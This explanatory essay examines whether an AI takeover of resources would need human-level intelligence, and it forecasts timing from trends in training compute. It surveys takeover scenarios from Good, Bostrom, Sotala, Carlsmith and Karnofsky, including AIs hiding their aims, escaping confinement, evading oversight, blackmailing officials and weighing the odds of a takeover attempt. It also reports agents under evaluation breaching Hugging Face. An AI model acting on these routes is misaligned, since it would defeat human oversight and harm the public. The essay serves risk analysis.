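# Whether an AI takeover of resources requires human-level intelligence, and how soon such AI could arrive at present spending

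## What the claim says and how the speed of progress is measured

An AI takeover is an outcome in which artificial intelligence systems gain lasting control of resources or institutions against the wishes of the humans who held them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research that more than 100 experts helped produce, traces worries about losing control of machines back to the computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. Many people who discuss takeover assume that AI could seize money, computers, industry or political power only once it matched or exceeded human intelligence.

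If the claim is right, an AI system less capable than human-level AI (AI that matches a capable human at virtually all cognitive tasks) might steal or break things, but it could not take over. Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive could then be used to estimate when takeover becomes possible. If the claim is wrong, the danger could start before human-level AI arrives, and those forecasts would not show when.

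The claim is that human-level intelligence is *necessary* for an AI system to take over resources. It also assumes that an AI system would try. The meanings of "takeover", "human-level" and "necessary" are all vaguer than they look, and so is the assumption that a system would try.

### What there is to take

The smallest takeover would be of a little money or computing power, such as a bank balance or some rented servers. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists earning or seizing such resources among the abilities that could undermine human control. People with no special talent steal this much every day.

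A large share of an economy is harder to take and much harder to keep, because owners, banks and courts can reverse a theft once they notice it. Control of a state means command of its army, police and taxes. A decisive strategic advantage goes further. It is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. A self-sufficient AI, one that could carry on if every human died, would need an industrial base of power plants, mines and factories that run without people.

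An AI system could achieve one kind of takeover without the others. For example, it might steer a government by blackmailing the right officials, yet own no factories and still depend on human electricians. Each kind of takeover therefore has its own capability threshold, the level of ability at which it becomes possible. Taking over mines could require human-level intelligence even if taking over bank balances does not.

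Loss of control is a related but weaker idea. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says control is lost when people can no longer reliably steer, constrain or shut down an autonomous AI system. Bengio and colleagues add that regaining control must be impossible or extremely costly. Under either definition, a system could be out of control while possessing almost no resources.

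### What "human-level" might mean

Human-level intelligence is often defined by comparison with one person. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and proposes testing for this with the test batteries psychologists use on people. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses a standard closer to the average person for "minimal AGI", which he defines as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*).

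A far more demanding standard is to match the top experts in every field at once, which no human does. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) reserves "full" AGI for a system that can do roughly all human intellectual tasks, on its own, at or beyond expert level. Legg's "full AGI" likewise includes creating new scientific theories and symphonies, and he expects it three to six years after minimal AGI. Two forecasters can therefore give dates five years apart just because they define AGI differently.

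Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) replaces a single threshold with several levels of performance. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) restates the cut-offs, with an "expert" system reaching at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults and a "superhuman" one outperforming everyone.

The comparison can also be with a whole organisation. A car company builds thousands of cars, though no employee could build one alone. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) applies this idea to AI, proposing that agents that each fall short of general intelligence could have it as a group, through a "patchwork" of complementary skills. This possibility makes the claim harder to judge. If a thousand limited agents together gained control of a bank, an observer who assessed them individually would conclude that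 AI below human level had done it, while an observer who assessed the group might conclude that human-level AI had.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) rejects humans as a yardstick because people differ too much in schooling, culture and tools to supply a fixed reference point. That is a fair objection to a mathematical definition but a weaker reason to stop using the term, since an employer can tell whether a system does a bookkeeper's job without a theory of the representative human. Musser gives a more useful warning in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Scientific American, September 2026) that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. For example, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

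After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. A model's performance also depends partly on the software around it. The paper cites Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which agents must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions in words. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

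### Enough is not the same as needed

Even a good argument that human-level AI could take over shows only that such AI would be sufficient, not that it is necessary. Similarly, a master locksmith can get into almost any house, but burglary does not require one, because a teenager can climb through an open window.

When companies and governments give AI systems passwords, payment accounts and control of machinery, they lower the level of ability an AI would need for a takeover, even if the AI itself doesn't change.

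Necessity and sufficiency also require different evidence. A single feasible route to takeover for a lesser system would refute the claim that human-level AI is necessary. Establishing the claim requires ruling out every route, including crude ones, separately for each resource. A lesser system that permanently kept stolen server time would refute the claim about servers but not the claim about states. It is also not obvious that human-level ability would be sufficient, since nearly every adult has it and very few control a state.

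### Why an AI system would seek resources at all

The usual explanation for why an AI would seek resources is instrumental convergence, the thesis that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues for this thesis and another, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. An AI system that aims to prove theorems or sell shoes will do better with more money and more computers, and it can't pursue its goal once someone has switched it off. A capable planner would therefore tend to seek survival and resources even if it wasn't designed to be greedy or malicious.

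In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful but denies that this determines what an agent will do. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because other things matter too. Most people want a salary, few rob banks, and even fewer try to rule the world. Evidence that AI systems acquire small sums or spare servers is therefore weak evidence that they would try to take over a state.

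Tarsney (2025) partly defends the thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* Tarsney treats an unknown goal as one drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance, and asks whether a rational agent would more often than not choose the option that leaves it with more power. For many pairs of options, however, nobody can say which gives more power without knowing the goal. The thesis predicts behaviour better for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. It is least informative about the weaker systems whose abilities are in dispute, so records of what those systems have done are a better guide.

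### Which abilities would matter

Bengio and colleagues list abilities that could enable a loss of control, and they call the list non-exhaustive.

| Ability | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Agentic capabilities | Acting autonomously, making and carrying out plans, delegating and using tools despite obstacles |
| Deception | Systematically producing false beliefs in others, including beliefs about the system's own aims |
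| Theory of mind | Inferring and predicting people's beliefs, motives and reasoning |
| Situational awareness | Using information about itself and its circumstances, such as the fact that it is under test |
| Oversight evasion | Getting round monitoring or disabling it |
| Persuasion | Convincing others to believe or do something |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Creating or maintaining copies or variants of itself |

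The list of abilities relevant to escaping human control does not include human-level intelligence. Each ability comes in degrees, and a system can be strong in one and poor in another. Bengio and colleagues call the abilities of current AI "jagged". A confidence trickster, for example, needs persuasion and theory of mind but not higher mathematics. However, taking over larger resources seems to require abilities that are not on the list, such as running a mine.

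According to Bengio and colleagues, experts do not agree on which combination of abilities an AI would need for a takeover, or at what level. The field has therefore not settled whether takeover requires human-level AI.

Ability alone would not be enough. Bengio and colleagues say the system must also have a propensity to use its abilities against human intentions, and people must give it an opportunity by deploying it close to critical systems, with access to the internet or cloud computing, or with permission to run code and move money. In February 2026 they judged that AI systems still lacked the necessary abilities. Agents lost track of long tasks, and models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent a server.

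Seven months later the UN panel, which Bengio co-chairs, announced that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present in a real system. The panel was responding to an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but warned that stopping this incident gives no assurance about more capable agents.

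### How forecasters measure speed

Forecasters usually estimate how soon AI will reach a given level by starting with training computation, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Models trained with more computation have consistently been better. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI last updated in November 2026, shows that training computation for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

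A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. The doubling time is another way to express this rate. A quantity that grows *g*-fold a year doubles every 12 × ln 2 / ln *g* months, or every 5.2 months for fivefold growth. On this fivefold trend, a lab that trains a model with 1 unit of computation today would use 5 units in a year, 25 in two years and 125 in three. If it instead added 4 units each year, it would use 13 in three years.

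Researchers also learn to get the same result from less computation. Effective compute is the physical computation multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms and data. If a new method needs only a tenth of the computation for the same ability, each unit counts as ten. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses effective compute to estimate when AI could transform the economy.

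Nobody knows the efficiency gain with any precision. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites three estimates that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halves every six to eight months, a gain of roughly three- to fourfold a year. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold. Some of the gap comes from differences in what was counted. An earlier threefold estimate covers 2012 to 2023 and only the initial phase of training, while the MIRI figure covers 2023 to 2025, includes later refinement, and measures how much less computation newer models need to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold.

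After three years, the lab's 125 physical units amount to 3,375 effective units if efficiency triples each year, but 125,000 if it grows tenfold each year.

The gain may depend on the scale at which it is measured. In an experiment that Epoch AI describes, the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at a small scale and 26 times as efficient with thirty times the computation. Some apparent progress in software may therefore come from old inventions yielding larger gains as training runs grow, in which case that progress would slow if spending on chips slowed.

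Effective compute is also an input, and ability need not grow at the same rate. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first models trained to reason step by step appeared in September 2024. Other measures show ability doubling. In July 2026 the journalist Olivia Le Poidevin reported a UN panel's estimate that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months. Training computation has a similar doubling time, but it measures what goes into a model rather than what the model can do.

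Once a lab has trained a model, it can run many copies on separate tasks at the same time. The number of copies depends on the supply of chips, and Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. Copies can also work faster than people. *Keep the Future Human* takes as a minimal baseline many AGIs running at 100 times human speed. A thousand of them would do about 270 years of one person's work in a day if the work could be divided cleanly among them, though much work can't be. Even at human speed, ten thousand copies of a model that matches one competent bookkeeper would form a workforce the size of a large firm's and might cross a capability threshold that no single copy could.

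## 1965 to 2014: Takeover as something only a superintelligence could do

In 1951 Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should therefore expect them to take control at some stage (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas by Muehlhauser, 2012). The best-known accounts of the next six decades kept this order, with machines first overtaking people and then taking control. The belief that only a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, could take over probably comes from these accounts.

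### Good's intelligence explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computers, imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design one better still, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

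Good did not describe a takeover. He mentioned that the human race might become redundant, but he also thought its survival depended on building such a machine early.

Good had little interest in a machine of merely human ability. B. V. Bowden, a British computing expert, had said on television that there was no point in building one, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that it would be uneconomical, but guessed that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he thought the hard part would be to match a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more than that, and one with the latent intelligence of the baby Newton only a small percentage more than the ordinary baby. If the gap between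 ordinary and extraordinary intelligence is that small, there is little reason to ask what a machine of ordinary intelligence could seize.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), later argued that Good had set the starting point for an intelligence explosion too high, since natural selection produced human intelligence without being able to write a computer science paper. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky guessed that an explosion would need much more than an improved version of existing self-optimising programs, but a good deal less than a fast, parallel copy of the mathematician John von Neumann. Such an AI would have to be good at building AI, but not necessarily at charming people.

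In Yudkowsky's fastest scenario, the AI seizes computing power before it becomes superintelligent, by buying or stealing access to far more hardware while it is still improving itself.

### Bostrom's takeover scenario

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) extended the idea of an intelligence explosion to explain how a machine might gain control of everything. In this scenario, researchers build a "seed AI" that helps to improve its own design. Eventually it does most of that work itself, and its abilities increase rapidly until it is, in Bostrom's words, "strongly superintelligent". It prepares a takeover only after reaching that level. It works out a long-term plan, hides its aims so that its programmers don't switch it off, and escapes confinement if it has to. Once it is strong enough not to need secrecy, it acts openly, perhaps by killing the humans who could oppose it.

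Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would help a superintelligence take over. *Superintelligence 8*, a guide that the researcher Katja Grace wrote for an online reading group in 2014, describes their uses.

| Superpower | Use in a takeover |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising its own intelligence |
| Strategising | Achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Getting support, steering people's actions, escaping control |
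| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, escaping control |
| Technology research | Creating weapons, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the takeover |

An AI's ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI that could out-hack any single person, but not all the world's security teams and their software together, would not have the hacking superpower.

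However, an AI would not need all six at the start. Bostrom thinks that an AI can use strength in one area to gain strength in others. For example, one that is very good at AI research could give itself social skills. A system could therefore start out narrow, but it would no longer be narrow by the time it was able to take over.

The scenario ends with the AI holding a decisive strategic advantage over the rest of the world. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* reconstructs the argument as a chain of premises, including that if people develop superintelligence, some superintelligent agent will probably gain such an advantage. At most, that premise makes superintelligence sufficient for takeover, not necessary. Readers could easily think it is necessary, because in Bostrom's story the intelligence explosion always comes before the takeover. Kaj Sotala later proposed a weaker threshold than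 world domination.

Bostrom also describes a much lower bar, the "wise singleton sustainability threshold". A singleton is an agent with no opponents and no internal conflicts, and a wise one is patient and careful about risks to its existence. Bostrom concludes that human intelligence is already enough for such an agent to eventually take over much of the reachable universe. In Bostrom's account, then, takeover is hard largely because of opposition, so an AI would need less ability if its opponents were less able or attentive.

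### How fast the explosion would go

Bostrom models the speed of the explosion with a short equation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that people and machines put into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Doubling the number of equally good researchers doubles the rate of progress if the problem stays equally hard, but the rate stays the same if the problem also becomes twice as hard.

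A simple example shows how much depends on recalcitrance. Suppose a system starts with an intelligence of 1, and the effort now going into it would add 1 a year. The table shows how its intelligence changes under four assumptions.

| Who supplies the effort | Recalcitrance | After 6 months | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human team of fixed size | Constant | 1.5 | 4 |
| The AI, in proportion to its intelligence | Rises with the square of intelligence | 1.4 | 2.6 |
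| The AI, in proportion to its intelligence | Constant | 1.6 | 20 |
| The AI, in proportion to its intelligence | Falls in proportion as intelligence rises | 2 | Infinite after 12 months |

An AI that improves itself could end up growing more slowly than one that people improve, if each step is hard enough. Observers would also learn little from the first six months, since all four systems would be between 1.4 and 2.

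In one of Bostrom's examples, the modelled quantity becomes infinite after 18 months, but as MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* points out, Bostrom offered the equations "for illustration only" and expected physical limits to prevent this. Later modellers tried to estimate the quantities in such equations from data.

Bostrom calls a transition from human-level AI to superintelligence slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. He thinks a fast or moderate transition is likely. He expects AI to attract a lot of attention and money once it reaches human level, and then to reach "crossover", the point where its own work drives most of its further improvement. Meanwhile, it could easily become more capable by running on more hardware or reading the whole internet.

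In *Superintelligence 6*, another of the reading-group guides, Grace doubted that crossover would come so easily. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. If its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast. A product has to help with nearly all of its makers' work before this feedback speeds them up much.

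A commenter in the same discussion also pointed out that an AI would probably have read most of the internet on the way to human level, so it couldn't gain much by reading it afterwards. This turned out to be true of language models, which developers train on a large part of the public internet from the beginning.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Bostrom argues from biology that a little more intelligence can bring a lot more power. Humans, he says, have only a slightly larger set of mental abilities than other apes, yet they dominate the planet. A machine slightly more intelligent than humans might dominate them in the same way.

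Yudkowsky argued that the comparison counts against the view that each gain in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees' brains, and evolution took about five million years to get from the ape-like *Australopithecus* to modern humans. But he also gave reasons not to read too much into this. Humans far outnumber chimpanzees, and speech and writing let humans pass on what they learn. Learning to accumulate knowledge may be a step that a species can take only once, and humans have already taken it, so a cleverer machine might not get a second gain of the same size.

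He answered that humans may have barely started sharing skills. They can't copy a skill from one brain to another or make a thousand duplicates of Einstein, but AI systems might be able to do the equivalent. He conceded that the first 1% of sharing might matter more than the next 98%, and that records of past growth could hardly settle the question.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the comparison in 2025 in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They liken intelligence to a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies out if each neutron releases slightly less than one more on average and runs away if it releases slightly more than one. A smooth increase in brain size might have carried human ancestors across a similar threshold. They say nobody knows where the threshold is for AI. A model three or four times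 larger might cross it, or it might take a new design and a decade of research.

Size alone is a poor guide to intelligence. By Yudkowsky and Soares's own figures, GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger than GPT-2, but the difference between them was not comparable to that between humans and chimpanzees. In 2013, Yudkowsky himself attributed most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees to better algorithms. However, the restated case doesn't depend on a threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares need to assume only that AI will keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people.

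The comparison also gives little reason to believe that takeover requires superintelligence. If the biological record shows a threshold for takeover, it lies between chimpanzees and humans, below human level. Humans took over the planet with human intelligence, large numbers and a lot of time. We can only guess whether there is another threshold above human level.

### Whether intelligence brings power

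The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed the comparison in a review of Bostrom's book. He argued that brains had grown far more before humans appeared than they did afterwards, and that the earlier growth brought no comparable gain in power. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to be to people what people are to mice. Davis asked whether it might instead be like an elephant to a mouse, since an elephant has a much larger brain but does not rule over mice. He also did not think greater speed would give a superintelligence that kind of power, because thinking faster only saves time.

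MIRI replied that saving time could be decisive. Bostrom had argued that physics allows minds at least a million times faster than the human brain. At that speed, a group of AI scientists no smarter than human ones could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years in a day.

This answer works well for tasks that consist of thinking, but less well for tasks that need experiments or mining. MIRI accepts that if a discovery required a new particle accelerator, the AI would have to wait for somebody to build one, and people could monitor the AI more easily. Yudkowsky likewise expected fast thinkers to have to wait for clumsy robotic hands unless they found a way around them.

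MIRI also imagines sending a person a thousand years into the past with all the modern knowledge and technology they wanted. The traveller might well become dominant without being more intelligent than the people around them. This suggests that an AI of human ability could take over if it had a large enough lead in technology.

Grace developed this point in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). The argument she criticises assumes that AI systems would gather power and resources because they were far more intelligent than people. Grace compares a Stone Age genius, who struggles to get a pot of water, with an average person in modern America, who can order drinks from across the ocean. The difference comes from what generations discovered and shared, and very little from either person's intelligence. An AI cleverer than any one person would still face a civilisation with a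 huge store of knowledge and tools.

The best reply is that an AI could use the same store, since it can read the libraries, buy the tools and share what it learns with its copies. Yudkowsky adds that shared knowledge and individual ability depend on each other. Even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly between their brains, he argues, they would probably never understand linear algebra. So Grace's objection does not show that AI would stay weak, though it does show that comparing one AI's intelligence with one person's is the wrong way to predict who would win.

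The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took the objection further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as their prehistoric ancestors but vastly more power, thanks to technology. They treat AI as one more such technology, so they compare AI acting alone with people who use AI. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people with simple tools at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They also expected companies and governments to adopt AI slowly in risky settings, which would leave time to limit what it may do.

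But people stay powerful through their tools only if the tools obey them and people can keep up with the tools. Yudkowsky argued that improvements in machine thinking would not transfer easily to human brains, which have no built-in way to connect to machines. He compared people in a fast AI economy to a poor country whose laws keep out foreign investment. A general who relies on one AI to check another also has to trust the AI doing the checking.

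If Grace, Narayanan and Kapoor are right, superintelligence might not be sufficient for takeover, and it also looks less necessary. An heir of average ability can control a large company because the law and the company's employees recognise the heir as the owner. If power comes mainly from technology, money and position, a fairly ordinary AI could have a great deal of power once it was put in the right position.

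### Which routes need extreme ability

In *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk* (2024), the philosophers Adam Bales, William D'Alessandro and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini give three reasons why AI systems that seek power might get it. The systems might be "supercapable", with far greater abilities than the smartest humans, and use those abilities to spread misinformation, develop weapons or make money on the stock market. There might be many of them, because software is easy to copy, and they might seize power together. Or people might give them power because they are useful, as when an army lets AI control its drones.

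Only supercapability requires extreme ability, and that ability need not be general. Bales and colleagues say the relevant skills are those useful for gaining power. An AI could therefore be supercapable with no talent for poetry or geology.

A takeover that relied on large numbers of AI systems would require each system to be competent and all of them to cooperate. Cooperation is less certain than competence, since copies with different instructions might work against one another.

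An AI may need very little ability to receive power that people hand to it. A system that controls drones has to fly them well or cheaply enough for an army to prefer it to pilots. This isn't a takeover while the army can take the drones back, but it becomes one if the system keeps control after its commanders want it to stop. That would take much more ability against an army that still has pilots and a working off switch than against one that has dismissed its pilots and can't fight without the system.

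### When people expected it

In 1962 Good suggested, "for what it is worth", that machines would set off explosive progress in science in 1978. By 1965 he thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec replaced the guess with a calculation based on the retina, which detects edges and movement in an image about ten million times a second. A computer program needs at least 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina takes about a billion instructions a second. The brain is roughly 100,000 times larger than the retina, so matching it would take about 100 trillion. Moravec extended the trend in the price of computing and concluded that cheap machines would reach this speed in the 2020s.

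The hardware forecast was good, as consumer graphics processors reached roughly that speed in the 2020s. But it did not show when human-level AI would arrive, because that also depends on software. Yudkowsky thought such extrapolations "entirely pointless" because better algorithms keep changing how much intelligence a given computer can produce.

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Bostrom sent a survey to 549 experts, including participants in two conferences and the 100 most cited AI researchers, and 170 answered. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2040 a machine could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and a 90% chance by 2075. That ability is a lower bar than human-level AI. According to the blog essay *The Intelligence Explosion*, the combined estimates were a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of such a machine and a 75% chance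 within 30.

Fewer than a third of those invited replied to the survey, and people who attend conferences on artificial general intelligence may be unusually ready to expect it. Müller and Bostrom also did not ask when AI could take over resources, but readers who assumed that takeover required superintelligence would have inferred from the survey that the danger would arrive between about 2040 and 2070.

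## 2016 to 2022: Arguments that less than superintelligence would be enough

In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), the researcher Kaj Sotala argued that several separate sequences of events can lead to an AI takeover and that any one of them would be enough. He was replying to the objection that long sequences of events rarely come true. In Bostrom's takeover story, for example, an AI has to become superintelligent, hide its aims, escape and then defeat everyone who opposes it. If each of five steps has a 50% chance, the chance of all five is about 3%. If there were five independent sequences, each with a 3% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 14%.

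Three of Sotala's routes are sudden. AI systems might redesign themselves to be more intelligent, they might design ever faster hardware to run on, or somebody might discover how to write a general AI when the world already had enough computers to run millions of copies. The fourth route is slow. To save money, companies give tasks to AI systems of limited intelligence, then upgrade them and give them more tasks, until the systems run large parts of society.

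Over the next few years, Sotala and others developed these ideas into arguments that takeover does not require superintelligence. Only some of these arguments also count against the claim that takeover requires human-level AI.

### Crucial capabilities

In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), Sotala asked what would happen if an AI had only the abilities needed to take over the world. He called these "crucial capabilities" and focused on manipulating people, attacking computers and making biological weapons. An AI with enough of these abilities would be dangerous even if it was bad at everything else, and people watching only for superintelligence might miss it.

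Sotala's argument implies that, in principle, a takeover does not require human-level AI. An AI that can break into any bank but can't plan a school timetable is not human-level. But Sotala did not say which combination of abilities would be enough or give an example of a narrower system that could take over, and he still described the systems as artificial general intelligence.

The abilities Sotala chose are also better suited to causing damage than to gaining control. He introduced the term "major strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to threaten a global catastrophe, meaning one that kills at least ten million people. This is a lower bar than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, but it concerns damage rather than control. An AI could kill that many people by releasing a deadly virus without gaining control of any resources.

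Sotala also pointed out that whoever controls a nuclear arsenal could start a third world war with ordinary human intelligence. But that person's power comes from being authorised to give the order, and starting a war is not the same as taking over. Damage could still lead to takeover indirectly. An AI might blackmail people by threatening to cause it, or, as Sotala suggests, a catastrophe might weaken institutions enough that the next AI to get out of control would meet less resistance.

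The ability an AI needs for takeover also depends on the world's defences. A virus that would devastate a country with no vaccine might do little harm to one that can produce a vaccine within weeks. An AI could therefore cross the capability threshold without improving, because a government had cut its public health budget or a bank had stopped updating its software. It could also improve for years and stay below the threshold if defenders improved faster. Predicting when takeover becomes possible requires a forecast of defences as well as of AI ability.

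An AI might not need to escape either. Sotala lists reasons people might release one deliberately: competition, crime, a belief that it deserves freedom, confidence that it is safe, or desperation, as when its owner is close to death. An AI could even be in charge while still confined, because no manager would want to risk their job by ignoring a company's AI adviser that had never been wrong.

Sotala combined these possibilities into four example scenarios.

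| Scenario | Strategic advantage | Ability at which AI turns on people | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classic takeover | Decisive | High | One AI improves itself, escapes and defeats humanity |
| The gradual takeover | Major | High | People hand over functions until AI systems make all the decisions |
| The wars of the desperate AIs | Major | Low | Many weaker AIs attack early and do catastrophic damage before people contain them |
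| Is humanity feeling lucky? | Decisive | High | Google follows its AI adviser until it dominates the world |

The only scenario with a low threshold is a catastrophe but not a takeover, because people contain the AIs and the AIs don't keep control of anything. Sotala's examples therefore support the idea that weak AI could be very destructive more than the idea that it could take over.

### When an attempt would be rational

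The desperate AIs attack even though they expect to lose. Each thinks a more capable rival will soon take over, so waiting would leave it with even less chance of getting what it wants.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith later set out general conditions for an AI to rationally attempt a takeover. It must be able to make plans, carry them out consistently and recognise takeover as an option. It must also care about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough for a takeover to succeed and produce the outcomes it wants. An AI that cares only about fetching coffee in the next five minutes has no reason to follow a plan that takes a year. Finally, it must prefer the attempt to its alternatives.

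A simplified version of this last condition is:

chance of success > (value of best peaceful alternative − value of failure) ÷ (value of success − value of failure)

Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0.

| Situation | Best peaceful alternative | Failure | Success | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI does fairly well by cooperating | 60 | 0 | 100 | 60% |
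| Failure is also very bad for it | 60 | −100 | 100 | 80% |
| It dislikes the lying or killing involved | 60 | 0 | 70 | 86% |
| A rival is about to take over | 5 | 0 | 100 | 5% |

Sotala's desperate AIs are in the last row. Judging by the table, a weak AI might steal server time long before it tried to control a state, because the theft is more likely to succeed and people may do little more than delete the stolen copy if it fails.

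Carlsmith's main point is that the traditional argument for AI risk assumes an AI so capable that it can take over easily and in many ways. Such an AI hardly needs to consider failure, and if it dislikes one method, it can choose another. A less capable AI has to weigh takeover against cooperation, so people can influence its choice by making cooperation more rewarding or takeover harder.

Carlsmith's conditions don't include human-level intelligence, and an AI could meet all of them while being unable to do many things people can do. However, they are conditions for attempting a takeover, and an AI that badly overestimated its chances could make the attempt and fail.

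### Why human level may be the wrong threshold

An AI could become dangerous before it is better than humans at everything, though people often assume the two would happen together. An AI's inability to do something is reassuring only if that ability matters for a takeover. For example, a system that is bad at recognising faces or understanding grief could still move money.

AI systems also have uneven abilities. By the time a system reaches human level at the weakest of the skills it needs for a task, it will probably be far above human level at others and still below it at things the task doesn't require.

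An AI may not need all the skills that people use. The first chess programs to beat the best players probably had worse judgement than a grandmaster, but they won by examining far more moves. Similarly, an AI that was bad at judging character might recruit accomplices by writing to a million people and keeping the few who agreed to help.

This argument directly denies that human-level AI is necessary. The best reply to it comes from Go, where programs that could beat the world's best players turned out to have a weakness that intermediate players could exploit once they knew about it. Go players have to keep to the rules, while a government fighting an AI could cut its power supply, change the passwords or arrest its accomplices. A missing skill that looks irrelevant could become decisive once opponents start looking for it. An AI with large gaps in its abilities might therefore win a quick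 contest but lose a long one, and taking over a state would probably take a long time.

### A population of human-level AIs

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity by outnumbering it. He used "defeat" to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He put aside why AIs would want to do this and asked readers to suppose that AIs all over the world were working together against people.

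Karnofsky imagined an AI that could do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training such a system takes far more computation than running it, so the computers that trained it can afterwards run a huge number of copies:

copies running for a year = training computation ÷ computation needed to run one copy for a year

Karnofsky assumed that training would take 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations a second. He adapted both numbers from the "biological anchors" report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Moravec's 1998 estimate for the human brain was also 10¹⁴ operations a second. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so one copy needs 3.15 × 10²¹ operations a year. Dividing 10³⁰ by this shows that the operations used for training could run about 317 million copies for a year.

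That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel at the time, and about 6% of the world's working-age population of five billion. Karnofsky regarded this number as a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each computer. Many of them might have the skills of highly paid scientists, engineers and traders. He concluded that their economy could become at least as large as the human one.

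### The same sum with 2026 figures

Labs are still far from Karnofsky's training figure of 10³⁰ operations. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in July 2026 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ for a leading model of 2026. Even the higher number is about 770 times smaller than Karnofsky's. If training computation keeps growing fivefold a year, labs will reach 10³⁰ in about four years.

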